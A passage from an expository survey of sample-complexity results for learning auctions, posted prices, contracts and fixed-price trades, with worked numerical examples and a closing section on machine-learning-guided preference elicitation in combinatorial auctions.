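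The number of parameters matters much more. In the auctions in the last row, the seller adds a fixed bonus to each possible allocation and chooses the one with the highest total of reported values plus bonus. With five bidders and ten items, there are about 60 million allocations. Balcan and colleagues cite their earlier proof that such auctions need exponentially many samples. If the seller gives bonuses only to a short list of allocations, the number of parameters falls to the length of the list.

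Favourable distributions also reduce the number of samples needed. If buyers are additive and a buyer's values for different items are independent, the error for one price per item is of order U/√m, regardless of the number of items. The proof treats each item as a separate problem with its own maximum profit, and under independence these maxima add up to U. A bound based on pseudo-dimension alone can't give this result, because the pseudo-dimension is at least k.

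### Estimation error and lost revenue

A large sample ensures only that the seller finds nearly the best mechanism in the chosen class. In the opening example with values of 1 or 2, a seller who considers only separate prices loses at least 11% of the optimal revenue, however much data they have. A richer class reduces this loss but increases the estimation error.

Balcan and colleagues balance the two by giving each class its own margin of error. Suppose a cinema chain can set one price for everyone, one for each of four groups of customers, or one for each of 25 groups. The main term of the margin grows with the square root of the number of groups. If the margin for a single price is 0.3, the comparison might look like this:

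| Groups | Best average profit on the sample | Margin of error | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

The chain should choose four groups. If it applied the margin for the richest class to all three options, it would choose 25 groups. For all the margins to hold at once, the seller must divide the permitted failure probability δ among the classes, and can give a larger share to the classes they expect to be most profitable.

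For some markets, theorems bound the revenue lost by using a simple class of mechanisms. Teng and Wang cite a result that item pricing earns at least a third of the optimal revenue from a buyer who wants one item and whose values for the items are independent.

### Near-optimal auctions for independent items

Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, aim for the optimal revenue among all mechanisms rather than the best within a simple class. They assume that every bidder's value for every item is independent and lies between 0 and H. They need only polynomially many samples in the number of bidders, the number of items, H, and 1/ε to come within ε of the optimal revenue.

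Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Round every sampled value down to a multiple of ε.
2. For each bidder and item, treat the rounded sample as the true distribution, and compute the optimal auction for these distributions.
3. Use this auction for new bids, after rounding them down too.

Because the sample determines the auction, the auction might fit the sample by chance. Gonczarowski and Weinberg bound this risk by counting the possible inputs to step 2. A rounded distribution depends only on how many of the m samples fall on each of about H/ε values. For n bidders and k items, there are at most (m + 1)^(nkH/ε) combinations, so step 2 can return at most that many auctions. The logarithm of this number grows only like log m, while the chance of badly misjudging any one auction shrinks exponentially in m. With two bidders, two items, values up to 1 and ε = 0.1, their inequality shows that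 about 1.9 million samples are enough to estimate the revenue of every possible output to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The optimal auction for the true distributions may not be among these outputs. But it doesn't depend on the sample, so the proof can add a rounded version of it to the list. The computed auction earns at least about as much as this version on the sample, and therefore nearly as much on the true distributions.

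This doesn't give a fast algorithm, because step 2 requires solving the multi-item problem for known distributions. With three bidders, five items and ten possible values, an auction has to specify an outcome for each of 10^15 combinations of bids. Computing the exact optimum is hard even for one buyer, and in 2018 no fast method was known for finding a nearly optimal auction. Gonczarowski and Weinberg assume an oracle performs step 2. Any fast method for known distributions would make their learner fast too.

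With several bidders, the learned auction is only approximately truthful, so a bidder may gain slightly by lying. A known conversion removes this incentive, but the number of samples it requires is exponential in the number of items. With one bidder, the learned auction can be exactly truthful.

The sample bound requires independence. Gonczarowski and Weinberg contrast the bound with an earlier result that learning a near-optimal mechanism takes exponentially many samples when a buyer's values for different items are correlated, even if there is only one buyer and that buyer is additive.

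### Posted prices for a buyer who wants one item

The number of samples needed is known much more precisely when the seller can only set item prices. For one buyer who wants at most one of k items, with independent values between 0 and 1, Teng and Wang prove that k/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to come within ε of the best prices. Earlier methods gave bounds of k²/ε², using the pseudo-dimension, and k/ε⁴. For 20 items and ε = 0.1, the main terms of these three bounds are 2,000, 40,000 and 200,000, respectively.

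For single-item auctions, Guo and colleagues relied on the fact that an auction designed for lower values earns at least as much when values are higher. The example with goods A and B shows that this is false here. Teng and Wang instead prove that if values rise only slightly, the revenue from any fixed prices can't fall by much, which is weaker but still sufficient. The proof shows that a slight rise in values can't greatly reduce the chance that the buyer chooses any given item.

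Their lower bound uses items that are rarely worth anything. Each is worth 1 with probability 0.5/k, 0.5 with probability 1/k, and 0 otherwise. The best prices are 0.5 for some items and 1 for the rest. A tiny shift in an item's probabilities determines which price is best, and each wrong price loses revenue on the order of ε/k. The number of samples must grow with k because only a fraction of about 1.5/k of them show a nonzero value for a given item.

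If the seller can use only pricing queries, each on a single item, roughly k²/ε³ queries are enough. Teng and Wang conjecture that this many are also necessary. Computing the best prices is NP-hard even when the distributions are known.

### Contracts

A contract specifies how a principal pays an agent whose effort the principal can't observe. Under a linear contract, the agent receives a fixed share α of the principal's reward.

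*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) gives an example in which success is worth 1 and the agent may take any of three actions. The actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. An action is worthwhile for the agent once α times its added chance of success covers its cost.

| Agent's share α | Actions taken | Chance of success | Principal's expected profit |
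|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | first | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | first and second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | all three | 1 | 0.20 |

The agent's behaviour changes at the shares α = 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5, which are the critical values. Between them the principal's profit falls linearly as α rises, so the best contract for this agent is at a critical value, α = 1/2.

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who must offer the same contract to many agents with different abilities and costs. Each sample describes one agent completely. Linear contracts have a single parameter, α, and its critical values serve as the hyperplanes, so the pseudo-dimension grows at most logarithmically in their number. If every agent has at most q critical values, m agents divide the range of α into at most mq + 1 intervals, and the profit targets divide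 each interval into at most m + 1 parts. Shattering m agents therefore requires 2^m ≤ (mq + 1)(m + 1), which limits the pseudo-dimension to 7 for q = 3 and to 18 for q = 1,000.

An agent who chooses one of n actions has at most n critical values. Dütting and colleagues prove that the pseudo-dimension is then of order log n. An agent who can combine actions may have up to 2^n critical values, but has far fewer if the actions are gross substitutes.

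The principal can remove even the dependence on log n by considering only a grid of shares. Raising α never leads the agent to choose actions with a lower expected reward, so if the reward is at most 1, rounding α up to the next multiple of 0.05 lowers the principal's expected profit by at most 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5,348 sampled agents are enough to estimate the expected profit from all 20 shares on the grid to within 0.025 with 95% confidence. The share with the highest observed profit then has an expected profit within 0.1 of the best linear contract's, however many actions the agents have.

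More flexible contracts set a separate payment for each outcome. If payments lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of outcomes divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors. If payments have no upper limit, the pseudo-dimension is about the same, but no finite number of samples is enough. The sample bound based on pseudo-dimension applies only when profits are bounded, and unlimited payments can lead to unlimited losses.

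The assumption that the principal sees each sampled agent's costs and chances of success is strong. If the principal sees only the outcomes of the agents' work, finding a near-optimal contract that sets a payment for each outcome can take exponentially many rounds, even when all agents are identical.

### Trades that everyone must accept

*The Sample Complexity of Uniform Approximation for Multi-Dimensional CDFs and Fixed-Price Mechanisms* (Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi, February 2026) studies an intermediary who offers a price to each of n buyers and sellers. The trade takes place only if all of them accept. For instance, the intermediary might offer a seller 0.4 and ask a buyer for 0.7, keeping 0.3 if both agree. After each attempt, the intermediary learns only whether the trade took place, not who refused.

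A grid of prices with steps of ε has about 1/ε^n combinations for n agents, and testing each one takes about 1/ε² attempts. For three agents and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 attempts in total. Castiglioni and colleagues need only about 1/ε³ attempts for any fixed n, up to logarithmic factors, even if the agents' values are correlated. Learning a price for just one buyer from yes-or-no answers also takes about 1/ε³ attempts.

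Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/ε non-overlapping boxes in the space of values can each have a probability of ε or more. The algorithm therefore repeatedly splits only the boxes that are likely to contain the agents' values. It also estimates the probabilities of some larger boxes, so that it can evaluate any combination of prices by adding a few estimates. If it added estimates for many small boxes instead, their errors would accumulate.

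The logarithmic factors limit this result to small markets, because their exponent grows in proportion to n.

### Prices that sell each item half the time

In *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) aim for high total value to the buyers rather than high revenue. Buyers with XOS valuations arrive in a known order, and each buys their favourite bundle of the remaining items at posted prices. No buyer can gain by lying, because their choices don't affect the prices they face.

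With one item, a good price p is one at which the item sells with probability 1/2. The seller then earns p/2 on average. Each buyer finds the item unsold with probability at least 1/2, and then gains any excess of their value over p. The average total value is therefore at least p/2 plus half of the average amount by which the highest value exceeds p, which is at least half of the average highest value. No rule that must decide as buyers arrive can guarantee more than half.

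An earlier method for pricing several items sets each item's price at half of its average contribution to the best allocation. Rare, very high values can dominate this average, as they can with expected revenue. Prices at which each item sells half the time are less sensitive to such values. In 2024, Paul Dütting and colleagues proved that these prices exist and can be learned from polynomially many samples, but the proof used a fixed-point argument and gave no fast algorithm.

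Rubinstein and Singla randomize the prices instead, which makes them much easier to find. Each item has its own learning algorithm, which maintains a probability distribution over a grid of prices. For each sampled set of buyers, the algorithm simulates the sale, finds the grid prices at which the item would have sold with the other prices fixed, and updates the distribution. For the real sale, the mechanism picks one training round at random and draws the prices from that round's distributions. Each item then only has to sell about half the time on average at the price levels the mechanism uses, rather than exactly half the time at one fixed set of prices.

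This guarantees at least a 1/2 − ε share of the best possible total value in polynomial time, using on the order of ln(ln k/ε)/ε² samples for k items. For ε = 0.1, increasing k from a thousand to a million raises this expression by only about 16%. Even a single sample guarantees a share of order 1/log log k.

### Learning values by asking the bidders

Simulating these sales requires the sampled buyers' full valuations, but in a real auction, bidders can't report a value for every bundle. With 98 licences for sale, each bidder would have to value about 3 × 10^29 bundles. Gianluca Brero, Benjamin Lubin and Sven Seuken therefore designed auctions that use a machine learning model to select which values to request from bidders.

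Their auction first asks each bidder for the values of a few bundles and fits a separate model of each bidder's valuation. It computes the allocation that would be best if the models were right, then asks each bidder how much they value the bundle they would receive. The answers improve the models, and the process repeats. The final allocation uses only values that bidders have reported, so model errors can affect it only by leading to poor questions.

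An auction's efficiency is the total value of its final allocation divided by the highest possible total. In simulated spectrum auctions, Brero and his co-authors found that their auction was more efficient than the combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used to sell spectrum. The improvement was larger when there were many licences.

Later versions replaced the original regression models with neural networks. Some also use demand queries, in which the bidder sees a price for every item and names their favourite bundle. Bidders usually find these easier to answer than value queries, which ask for the exact value of a bundle. Feldman notes that demand queries are also more powerful, because a polynomial number of them can reveal the value of any bundle, while for many kinds of valuation a polynomial number of value queries can't answer a demand query, under standard assumptions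 about computation.
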